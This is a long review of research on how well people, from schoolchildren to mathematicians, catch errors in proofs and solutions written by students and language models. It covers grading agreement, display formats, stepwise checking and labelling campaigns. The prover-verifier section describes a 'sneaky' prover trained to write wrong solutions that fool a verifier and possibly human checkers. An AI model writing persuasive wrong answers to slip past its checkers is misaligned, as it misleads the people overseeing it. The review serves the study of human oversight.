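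The logarithm argument split Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians six to six. It tries to show that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The usual rule for integrating x^k breaks down at k = −1, because it divides by k + 1. The argument therefore writes the integral for other values of k as

(x^(k+1) − 1) / (k + 1) + c

and lets k approach −1. The fraction does approach ln x. However, the argument takes for granted that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is true here but not in general. The mathematicians raised other doubts. One couldn't tell which definitions of e and the logarithm the writer was using, and another thought the argument was probably valid but relied on a lot of hidden assumptions.

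In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians also disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians, which suggests different standards, since there is no obvious reason for applied mathematicians to be more careless. But those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, as one would expect if they had found a fault that the others had overlooked.

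Mathematicians disagree much less often about conventional proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. More than 98% agreed about each of the three typical ones, according to a summary by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), while 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a visual one. The mathematicians knew that these two proofs were unusual and that colleagues might judge them differently.

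### Grading coursework

In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) sampled 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question on an assignment in a computer science course. The question had five parts. One of three graduate teaching assistants and one of three undergraduate teaching assistants independently graded each answer. They chose from a fixed list of descriptions for solution quality (how correct the proof is) and writing quality (how clear it is).

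The two assistants chose the same description 87% of the time for solution quality and 95% of the time for writing quality. They disagreed on 20 of the 150 judgments of solution quality, and 17 of those disagreements were in two parts of the question, where agreement was 73% and 70%. None of these figures are corrected for agreement by chance.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that the assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed an error. The disagreements don't show how many errors the assistants missed in total, because an error that both missed counts as agreement. They also don't show whether graduate assistants catch more errors than undergraduates, because there was no gold label to score either group against. An older OpenAI model, o3-mini, also graded the answers and agreed with the assistants on solution quality only about two thirds of the time. Many of those disagreements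 were about severity, and the model often identified a real mistake but graded it lower than the assistants did.

Grades on a scale are harder to interpret than verdicts of valid or invalid. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), four professors scored six undergraduate proofs out of 10 and described what they value in a well-written proof. They later evaluated three of the proofs again. A score of 7 might mean a valid proof with clumsy writing or a well-written proof with a gap. Calculating a catch rate would require a separate verdict on whether each proof is valid.

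### Student errors and model errors

The mathematicians caught every flawed argument, but they may not do as well on proofs written by models, because bad student proofs tend to look bad. The odd-and-even argument in effect equates n with 3n + 1, which gives a mathematician good reason to distrust the rest. Four of Weber's eight participants said they were quicker to assume that a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to find a justification if a colleague had.

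This habit makes sense with human authors, because people who write fluently about a subject usually understand it. But models can use every term correctly and still make the kind of mistake that Tao said no human would make. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, note that language models tend to make up plausible-sounding answers when they can't answer reliably, which they say made early models largely unsuitable for teaching. A mathematician who reads a polished model proof as if a colleague had written it may assume that an unexplained step can be justified when it can't.

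Experts may also disagree more about what a proof can assume when a model wrote it. Weber's participants could imagine what course the writer of the gap argument was taking. A model isn't taking a course, so unless the problem states which theorems a proof may use, each grader has to decide which ones to allow.

The flawed arguments were also short and far below the mathematicians' level. Weber showed his participants a correct 20-line proof about perfect numbers, adapted from a journal article. Four accepted it, one called it probably valid, and three gave no verdict because they couldn't tell whether one step was justified. The participants had at most 45 minutes for all the harder arguments, but many readers of model-written proofs are short of time too.

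The students would probably show the same weaknesses when checking proofs written by AI models. They concentrated on formulas and mostly noticed mistakes in notation and algebra, which strong models now rarely make in proofs.

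## Controlled experiments with people judging model-written solutions

Training a language model to get more answers right can make its solutions harder for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found this in an experiment on *legibility*, or how easily a reader can tell whether an argument is correct. AI companies often improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training favors whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the training doesn't favor solutions that a person can follow.

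### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that depends partly on how easy a solution is to check. People can't judge every solution during training, so a small model took their place. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions to grade-school word problems, and the small one, the *verifier*, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computation, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The training ran in rounds:

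1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using an answer key.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training material and started the next round.

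The sneaky role exposes the verifier's weaknesses. If a trick fools the verifier in one round, the verifier trains on it in the next, and the trick stops working.

The sneaky solutions changed a lot over the rounds. An early one, for a problem about lemonade sales, consists mostly of speculation about the seller's motives. A later one is for a problem in which two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. It gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to 4 gallons instead of 3, and has each person pay $100 instead of $75. It reads like an ordinary worked answer, as does the firewood solution from the same model.

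### 75 people with 45 seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues then hired 75 contractors to judge solutions from several stages of training. Some solutions came from the original model, which had been trained on many mathematical derivations written by people. Others came from a model rewarded only for correct answers, after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The rest came from the helpful prover at the end of each round.

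Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage, so guessing would be right half the time. They had 45 seconds to click "True" or "False", without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. Their instructions were to judge the whole solution, be lenient about clumsy language, and guess if they ran out of time. OpenAI paid them for completing tasks and never told them whether a verdict was right. Each contractor worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors whose results were no better than chance.

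| Source of the solutions | How often the model was right | How well contractors judged the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Least often | Reliably |
| Model trained only for correct answers | Most often | Less accurately and more slowly |
| Helpful prover, last round | In between | About as well as for the original model |

OpenAI reported that contractors made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from a model trained only for correctness as they did judging the original model's solutions. Guessing would have produced errors half the time, so their error rate on the original model's solutions was probably not much above 25%. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, which is where a human check would be most useful. As training went on, the solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. By the end they were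 largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly from round to round. Training the prover to write for a weak model had also made its solutions clearer to people, even though the training used no human feedback on legibility.

The published results combine missed errors and false alarms into a single accuracy figure, so they don't show whether training a model for correct answers makes contractors miss more errors, reject more correct solutions, or both. A contractor who finds a solution confusing might accept it because they see no error, or reject it because they can't confirm that it's right.

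The choice of problems may also explain part of the drop in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues excluded every problem that a model always got right or always got wrong. A strong model always gets the easy ones right, so its remaining problems were probably harder. This can't be the whole explanation, because the helpful prover was also much stronger than the original model, and contractors judged its solutions just as accurately.

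The 45-second time limit makes the results harder to apply to other readers. With a few minutes, most adults could solve a grade-school problem themselves and compare answers, and the differences might disappear. The limit is a reasonable model of a busy person skimming an answer, but a poorer model of someone reading a proof beyond their level, who would still lack the necessary knowledge after another hour.

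### The ten-person pilot

The abstract by Kirchner and colleagues also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. This finding comes from an earlier pilot with only ten contractors, who had one minute per solution. If it holds, it would be important because it would mean that text optimized to fool a small model also fools people.

The contractors in the pilot saw the solutions in order, starting with the earliest round, over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results, and they label the pilot "potentially flawed". Practice should have made the contractors better, so it can't explain a decline, but fatigue or boredom would have produced one. The main experiment assigned solutions at random but did not include the sneaky ones.

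There is some separate evidence that the sneaky solutions became subtler. When the researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution, the average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. The later solutions were mostly sound but contained a serious mistake, which GPT-4 could still detect when it rated the portions separately.

### The legibility tax

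Training the model to write checkable solutions improved its accuracy only half as much as training it for correct answers alone, according to OpenAI. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points, with the checkable model solving 60% of the problems and the model trained only for correct answers solving 80%.

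Part of this loss may be avoidable. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, and a good way to find an answer is not always a good way to present it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer by any method and another to turn the result into something readable.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a *solver* only to reach correct answers, then trained a *translator* to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the final answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers, and the verifier learned from them.

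| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee point out that the prover in their ordinary game could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of its poor score.

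Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but this doesn't show that readers can judge them more accurately. A translator that preserves the solver's answers also preserves its mistakes. About 43% of the translated solutions end in a wrong answer, and tidier writing could make those mistakes easier to spot or more convincing. The training penalizes convincing translations of wrong answers, but only an experiment with people could show whether that is enough.

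### Undergraduates and professors checking proofs

Even without a time limit, people sometimes give full marks to a wrong proof. In April 2023, Collins, Jiang and colleagues invited volunteers to use three OpenAI models, all now long out of date, as assistants on undergraduate proof problems through a platform called CheckMate (*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, 2023). The volunteers ranged from undergraduates to professors and didn't know which model they were talking to.

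Before each problem, volunteers rated from 0 to 6 how confident they were that they could solve it alone. They then rated every reply for correctness and for helpfulness, again from 0 to 6. The study collected 261 exchanges from 25 entries.

Volunteers' ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83. The two sometimes differed, as when a volunteer found a reply with several critical errors somewhat useful because it had the structure of a correct proof and named the right theorem. But the same person gave both ratings, so volunteers who missed an error would probably have rated the reply as both correct and helpful. The correlation therefore doesn't show that replies rated helpful were correct.

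Some volunteers who doubted they could solve a problem themselves rated a wrong reply "completely correct". One such reply equated a matrix with its transpose (its mirror image across the diagonal), though the two are not equal in general. Another contained a claim about divisibility that holds only for even n. Collins and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how often such ratings occurred, or how often confident volunteers made the same mistake.

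William Hart, a number theorist on the team, describes an error by GPT-4 that shows how easy such slips are to miss. The task was to prove that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no integer solutions when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 correctly reasoned that a must be odd, so a = 2k + 1 for some integer k. Expanding the power gives

aⁿ = 1 + 2kn + 4s

for some integer s. GPT-4 then rewrote the original equation as 1 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ. But the left side is only aⁿ, and the equation has another 1 in it. Hart calls this a "beguiling step" that a human might overlook. The missing 1 is easy to overlook because the line already begins with a 1.

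One volunteer later admitted to often being too lazy to check a long proof, and noticed a false estimate only when rereading the whole conversation at the end. Another compared the task to grading homework, which is easy when everything is right or everything is wrong, but harder when valid arguments are mixed with mistakes.

Two of the problem statements had errors, which the researchers discovered after the study had started and left in to see who would notice. One, a theorem about approximating an irrational number by fractions p/q, required p to be positive, which makes it false for negative numbers. Experienced mathematicians tended to rely on the version they remembered and mentally correct the one on the screen, which makes it easy to miss a proof of the wrong statement.

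CheckMate can't show whether the professors caught more errors than the undergraduates, because each volunteer asked their own questions and rated only the replies they received. Most replies were also not independently checked for correctness, so a high rating could mean that the proof was good or that the volunteer missed its errors.

### Learners who miss a tutor's errors

People who ask a chatbot for help with mathematics usually aren't trying to check its answers. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, used it while working through practice problems and could consult an online textbook or a search engine at any time. They could also report a problem with any reply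 using a button under it, and could earn a small bonus for doing so.

On average, a learner had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the 15% could understate how many they caught, but the low scores suggest that most errors went unnoticed.

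Many learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is efficient for an expert, but a beginner may know too little for a conflict to arise. Others assumed the chatbot knew better because it sounded fluent and confident. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often. When the chatbot made errors, accuracy on the practice problems fell more among learners who knew little statistics. According to the release, people with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. The release doesn't include that comparison for learners who knew little statistics.

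People do much better when asked to judge whether a solution is correct. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four short solutions by GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice physics questions, two of which were solved incorrectly. The students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgments (92%) and the correct ones in 16 of 76 (21%). Students who used AI more often judged less accurately. The two studies differ in subject, readers and kind of error, so the gap between 15% and 92% has several possible causes. One is surely that the engineering students knew some answers might be wrong and their only task was to look for mistakes.

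Shorter replies may help learners too. In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), learners caught more of the errors that involved faulty logic when the chatbot wrote less, though they didn't consult other resources any more often. The researchers also tried a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply, so its warnings didn't show which replies were wrong. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

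### How prior knowledge changes the catch rate

The clearest numbers on prior knowledge come from a study of children, *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*. In 2023, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had a robot read out ChatGPT's answers to curriculum questions at an English primary school. The 77 pupils, aged roughly 7 to 11, wrote down their own answer to each question before hearing the robot's. They then rated the robot's answer on a scale of five faces, where the middle face meant "undecided".

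The children rejected 72% of the wrong answers. The results look quite different for pupils who had solved the problem themselves and those who hadn't:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil had solved the problem | 176 of 217 (81%) | 22 of 533 (4%) |
| Pupil had not solved it | 156 of 243 (64%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |

Children who couldn't solve the problem rejected 64% of the robot's wrong answers, but they also rejected 44% of its correct ones. They were probably comparing the robot's answer with their own and rejecting it if the two differed. A child whose own answer was wrong would then reject the robot's answer whether it was right or wrong. Like checking against an answer key, this strategy can't catch a wrong explanation of a right answer. The pupils rejected only 103 of the robot's 297 partly correct answers (35%), a category that seems to include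 correct answers with wrong explanations.

The classroom made checking easier in some ways. After each wrong answer, the robot apologized and read out the correct one, so the pupils soon learned that it made mistakes. They also sat together in groups and may have influenced one another.

Adults with more prior knowledge seem to have the same advantage. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to one of four groups for twelve mathematics problems. One group received no feedback, and the other three received model-written feedback that never contained errors, contained them half the time, or always contained them. Learners with higher scores on a preliminary test were better at recognizing inaccurate feedback. But learners rated how accurate the feedback seemed, and those ratings can't be used to calculate what share of the errors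 they caught.

Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved significantly, and more than those who had no feedback. They also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly, perhaps because feedback that is often right is harder to distrust. The study tested learners on the same questions before and after, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

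### Who has read the same solutions

Few studies compare how people of different skill levels judge identical model-written text, and those that do cover a narrow range of skill. Helal and colleagues gave students in Years 3, 4 and 5 questions from the same pool, all at Year 3 level. The catch rates were 72%, 73% and 72% respectively. Having solved the particular problem made a large difference to the catch rate.

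Steinbach and colleagues compared learners with more and less knowledge of the same material, but no mathematicians took part. Kirchner and colleagues varied the text but used one pool of contractors, whose mathematical education they don't describe. In these experiments, non-specialists, trained labelers and experts never all judged the same model-written mathematics, so the results can't show how much a better-trained reader would have caught. Collins and colleagues published their volunteers' conversations and proposed having outsiders evaluate them. Showing the same replies to undergraduates and professors would provide the comparison that CheckMate could not.

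## Experiments comparing stepwise checking with judging the whole

Three changes to the checking task might help a weaker reader catch more errors. The first is to *show the steps* more clearly, for instance by putting each line of the firewood solution in its own box. The second is to *require a verdict on each step*, so the reader must mark "November has 11 days" as right or wrong before going on. The third is to *give different steps to different people*, who each judge one step without seeing the rest.

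People call all of these step-by-step checking, but evidence that one of them works doesn't show that the others do.

Most of the experiments have tested displays. In two out of three, readers found more errors when the display was more structured. No published experiment seems to have compared judging each step with giving a single verdict on the whole for the same mathematics. The nearest test of dividing an argument among several people used film reviews. It is therefore still mostly unknown whether breaking an argument into steps helps weaker readers catch a larger share of errors.

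### Showing the steps more clearly

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates to find errors in solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K. They randomly assigned each student to one of four formats:

- *Plain text* presents the steps as ordinary paragraphs, the way a chatbot would.
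- *Interactive text* shows one step at a time.
- *Pseudo-code* turns each step into a line of a simple program and keeps track of the variables.
- The *graph* draws the quantities as boxes and connects them with arrows for the calculations.

The three interactive formats also kept the problem in view beside the solution, summarized its key numbers and gave each quantity its own color.

Each student judged ten solutions without a time limit. Nine contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit or a missing step. Students who thought a solution was wrong also had to say which step was wrong.

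| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text significantly, both on verdicts and on finding the wrong step. They did not differ significantly from one another on verdicts, and no two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and time, which is probably a copying error. They give separate statistics for the comparisons with plain text.

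Only one of the ten solutions was correct, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. The interactive formats might therefore have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. However, suspicion alone would rarely lead a student to the right step, because each solution had four to seven steps. Given the single correct solution, an accuracy of 73.5% means that plain-text readers caught between 71% and 82% of the errors. Graph readers must have caught more, between 84% and 95%. The ranges for the other two formats overlap with that for plain text.

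One correct solution per student is too few to say much about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix to cover all nine types of error without tiring the students.

The plain-text group also read the solution in steps and had to identify the wrong one. The experiment therefore compares ways of displaying steps, and doesn't show what happens when readers give only an overall verdict. It also can't show which feature helped. Presenting one step at a time may not have mattered much, since the pseudo-code format didn't do this and its readers performed about as well as those with interactive text.

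The students had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, so they could have solved these problems themselves. The display probably helped them keep track of what they were reading. It might be less helpful to a reader who doesn't know enough to judge a step.

More structure can also make errors harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people explanations by GPT-5 in six formats, including an ordinary chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller questions. Participants preferred the formats with a plan or smaller questions, but they were better at detecting and locating planted errors in the ordinary chain of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also more often reported errors in correct explanations, and they trusted the explanations highly but had little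 willingness to check them.

These results may differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, who displayed the same reasoning in four ways, because Lim and colleagues had the model write a new explanation for each format. These explanations averaged fewer than four steps, so checking a plan may have taken more effort than it saved. Only a third of the problems were mathematical; the rest tested logic or the ability to combine facts. Still, a company that chose a format by asking users which one they liked could end up with one that makes errors harder to find.

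### Marking what a step depends on

Both of those experiments used short solutions. In *Ender*, Harriman, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a display for geometry proofs on 12 American secondary school students. The students had up to seven minutes to check each of eight proofs, five of them flawed. All of them saw the layout used in American classrooms, with statements in one column and reasons in another. For half of the students, the software also drew arrows from earlier steps to the steps that relied on them, and marked on the diagram what the proof had established so far.

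One of the flawed proofs uses the side-angle-side rule to conclude that two triangles are congruent. The rule requires two pairs of equal sides and equal angles between those sides. The proof has the equal sides, but its equal angles are not between them. When a student selects this step, the software colors the required angles red and displays a red question mark to show that a supporting step is missing.

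Students with these aids answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.2% for students with the ordinary layout. They did about 36 percentage points better both at saying whether a proof contained a mistake and at finding the first wrong step. Misremembering what the proof had already established led to 42 wrong answers among students with the ordinary layout, compared with 13 in the other group. The scores combine correct and flawed proofs, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

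The effect is large, but a red question mark showed the students where to look for the gap. Harriman and colleagues had entered into the software in advance what each step relied on and how to mark the diagram, so the students had help from people who already knew where the errors were. To mark gaps in a new proof by a language model, software would have to identify missing support reliably, and would then be doing much of the checking itself.

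### Proofs in levels

Researchers have tested an idea similar to Lamport's on hundreds of students, but they measured comprehension instead of error detection. The idea is Uri Leron's, who proposed in 1983 that proofs be presented in levels, with a summary of the main ideas at the top and the details below. Passages between the levels can explain why the proof proceeds as it does. Leron mainly wanted to help students understand the argument, rather than to expose gaps as Lamport did.

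One of Leron's examples is a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The usual version starts by multiplying two numbers that leave remainder 1, and the reader learns why only near the end. Leron's version starts with the plan, which is to assume there are only finitely many such primes and reach a contradiction by constructing a number M that none of them divides but that must have a prime factor of this kind. It then defines M and shows that M has these properties.

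For *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), Fuller, Weber and colleagues recruited 300 students from 50 leading American mathematics departments. Each student read either this proof or one from calculus, in its ordinary or structured version, and then answered questions without looking back at it. The table shows how many answered correctly. The calculus test had two questions about justification.

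| Question | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, structured | Primes, ordinary | Primes, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Use the method elsewhere | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Identify how the proof justifies or uses a claim | 85%, 85% | 88%, 80% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Readers of the structured calculus proof were better at choosing a summary, and readers of the structured primes proof were worse at applying it to an example. The structured versions gave no clear advantage on the questions about justification, which come closest to what a checker does.

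In separate interviews, 14 of 18 students complained that the structured proofs "jumped around". When a claim was far from its justification, students forgot one while looking for the other. One student drew arrows between claims and their justifications, much as the software by Harriman and colleagues does automatically. Students also found the summary more useful when they already knew the method, so a summary may help least when a proof is unfamiliar.

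None of these results measure how often students catch errors, because the proofs were correct. A student could summarize a proof well and still miss a false step, or spot one without understanding the whole proof. The students also had almost no practice with the format. More recent work often measures comprehension too. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) compared an interactive proof display with a written proof and a chatbot by asking participants comprehension questions and having them put the lines of a proof in order.

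### Responding to every step

Researchers could test whether requiring a verdict on every line helps by giving two groups the same solutions and asking one group to judge each line and the other to give a single verdict. None of the experiments on displays did this. The closest evidence comes from students who had to explain each line of a proof, and those proofs were again correct.

In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) taught students to look for the main idea in each line and to explain the line using earlier ones or their own knowledge. The training took about 20 minutes. A control group spent a similar time reading about the history of right-angled triangles.

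In the first experiment, 76 students read an ordinary version of the primes proof, then reread it one highlighted line at a time, commenting aloud on each. Students with training scored 18.2 out of 28 on a comprehension test, and the others scored 14.2. The difference is almost one standard deviation, which is large for such a short lesson.

The control group also had to stop and comment on every line, so stopping can't explain the difference. When they stopped, the trained students supplied more of the warrants that a checker has to find. On average they gave 6.0 explanations based on a definition, theorem or idea that the proof didn't state, compared with 3.2 in the control group. A form that only asks for "right" or "wrong" on each line might give little help to readers who don't know what to ask about the line.

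Hodds and colleagues got similar results in more natural conditions. In a second experiment, 28 students read proofs silently while a device tracked their eyes. The trained students scored 7.56 out of 10 on comprehension and the others 5.56. Training also made students look from one line to another more often, though reading times did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, 107 students took part during ordinary lectures, with 15 minutes of training. The effect was smaller, at 0.41 standard deviations, and was 0.35 on a different proof 20 days later.

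Hodds and colleagues suggest that students may overlook errors because they don't read thoroughly enough, rather than because they can't follow the logic. If so, the training should help students catch more errors, but Hodds and colleagues didn't test this. The training could also cause more false alarms, because a reader who looks for a reason behind every line may reject a correct line if they can't think of the reason for it.

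Giving students the explanations may work less well. Hodds and colleagues describe an earlier study by Roy, Alcock and Inglis in which some students used proofs with highlighting, arrows and a recorded commentary. They retained less than students who read only the text, perhaps because they had less need to work out explanations for themselves. A display that gives a plausible reason for every line could also make a checker less likely to question the proof, although a checker doesn't have to remember it for weeks.

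Researchers have used language models to compare judging a proof step by step with judging it as a whole. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that having a model split each proof into steps and judge them one by one worked no better than having it judge the whole proof at once. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a result more favorable to stepwise checking on 21 expert-graded proofs. A system that checked every deduction verified all but three of the valid proofs, but it had more trouble with flawed proofs that made false mathematics look rigorous.

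Strict checking by models can also leave most answers without approval. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, had models approve an answer only if its steps passed inspection. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the share of approved answers that matched the answer key rose by 46 percentage points under this rule, but the system approved only 21% of attempts. Across several sets of problems, 87.6% of the approved answers were right, compared with 82.9% for a method that chose answers by how often the model repeated them. Both methods used similar amounts of computing and answered the same share of questions, and the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

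These are weak grounds for predicting what people would do. Requiring a verdict on each step is supposed to help people who would otherwise get bored and skim, but a model may miss errors for quite different reasons.

### One step per person

Ought's 2020 trial is the closest test of giving different steps to different people. A participant read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and argued for the claim using smaller claims and quotations. Another participant chose quotations that might undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review then each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought combined several judges' estimates for each step and rejected the claim if any step looked too weak.

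| What the judges saw | Judgments collected | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 826 | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations, as one step | 344 | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 | 65% |
| An argument split into about four steps | 1,552 | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 69% |

When the arguments were split, the judges caught 96% of the false claims but also rejected 58% of the true ones. Even these figures are too favorable, because Ought chose the rules for combining estimates after seeing the data, looking for rules that would make more than 80% of the accepted claims true. Under another reasonable rule, the judges caught about two thirds of the false claims and rejected half of the true ones.

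Judges who saw an argument did better than those who saw only the claim, which shows that evidence helps but not that splitting does. A fairer test of splitting compares the split argument with the claim plus quotations, which each judge assessed as a single step. Accuracy was 69% with the split argument and 65% with the claim plus quotations, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real. Splitting took more than four times as many judgments. The split arguments also included extra claims, so the two versions differed slightly in content.

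Ought also examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under one rule. In eight, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its politics. As in a proof with a missing case, the judges had no obviously false sentence to reject.

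Mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 cases where judges rejected a true claim. So even if less skilled people divide the checking among themselves, someone skilled still needs to write the steps.

Ought called the method brittle because judges disagreed so much about individual steps. It still hoped that larger arguments with simpler steps would work better, and that untrained judges could eventually spot-check experts' arguments in fields they didn't know. Mathematics might suit the method better because whether a line follows is less open to interpretation than a critic's tone. But a line of a research proof, unlike a quotation from a film review, may take years of training to understand.

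### Whether weaker readers catch up

No published experiment seems to have asked readers of different skill levels to check the same mathematics both step by step and as a whole. Hodds and colleagues came closest, testing students from all three years of a mathematics degree. Third-year students understood the proof best, and the training did not help any year significantly more than the others, so there was no sign that it narrowed the gap between beginners and more advanced students. However, the groups were small, and the test measured comprehension rather than checking.

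The experiments on displays did not include expert mathematicians for comparison. Undergraduates who had the graph still misjudged about one in seven solutions to grade-school problems. There is no evidence so far that step-by-step checking helps weaker readers catch as many errors as experts do.

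## What labelling campaigns show about trained labelers

AI companies have paid people to judge far more steps than were judged in any experiment, mostly to produce training data. *Outcome supervision* trains a model with feedback on the final result only, which an answer key can supply. *Process supervision* uses feedback on each step, and at first people had to read every step to provide it. The records of these campaigns show how companies selected trained labelers and, in some cases, how often the labelers agreed. They show much less about how many errors the labelers would have found unaided, because almost all the labelers could see the right answer.

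### Marking the first mistake in grade-school solutions

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, along with reference solutions. The annotators had to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right solution.

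The researchers, who worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, first tested candidates on four solutions in which three of the researchers agreed on the first major mistake. To join the project, candidates had to find that mistake in at least three of the four solutions, and only 21 of 91 did. If all 91 had been equally skilled, this 23% pass rate would mean that each had about a 44% chance of finding the mistake in any one solution. The candidates surely differed in skill, and some may have misunderstood the instructions rather than the mathematics. Still, most people who applied to check grade-school arithmetic did not meet the researchers' standard.

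The researchers collected duplicate labels for a fifth of the training problems. They then removed four annotators who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time, along with the 21% of the training data those four had labeled. When the researchers looked at the disagreements, they found that these four were usually wrong.

The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers measured it on the same solutions they had used to decide which annotators to remove. They had also chosen training problems that the model tended to get wrong, and a wrong final answer usually comes with a fairly obvious mistake.

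Agreement was much worse on solutions with a correct final answer. Annotators gave the same overall verdict on 87% of these, but kappa was only 0.34. They accepted most of the solutions, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. The table shows how often they found a wrong step in solutions by three of the ten models tested.

| Model | Both annotators found an error | At least one did |
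|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers only | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| Trained to imitate human solutions | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Best model, trained with a reward model | 0.0% | 6.8% |

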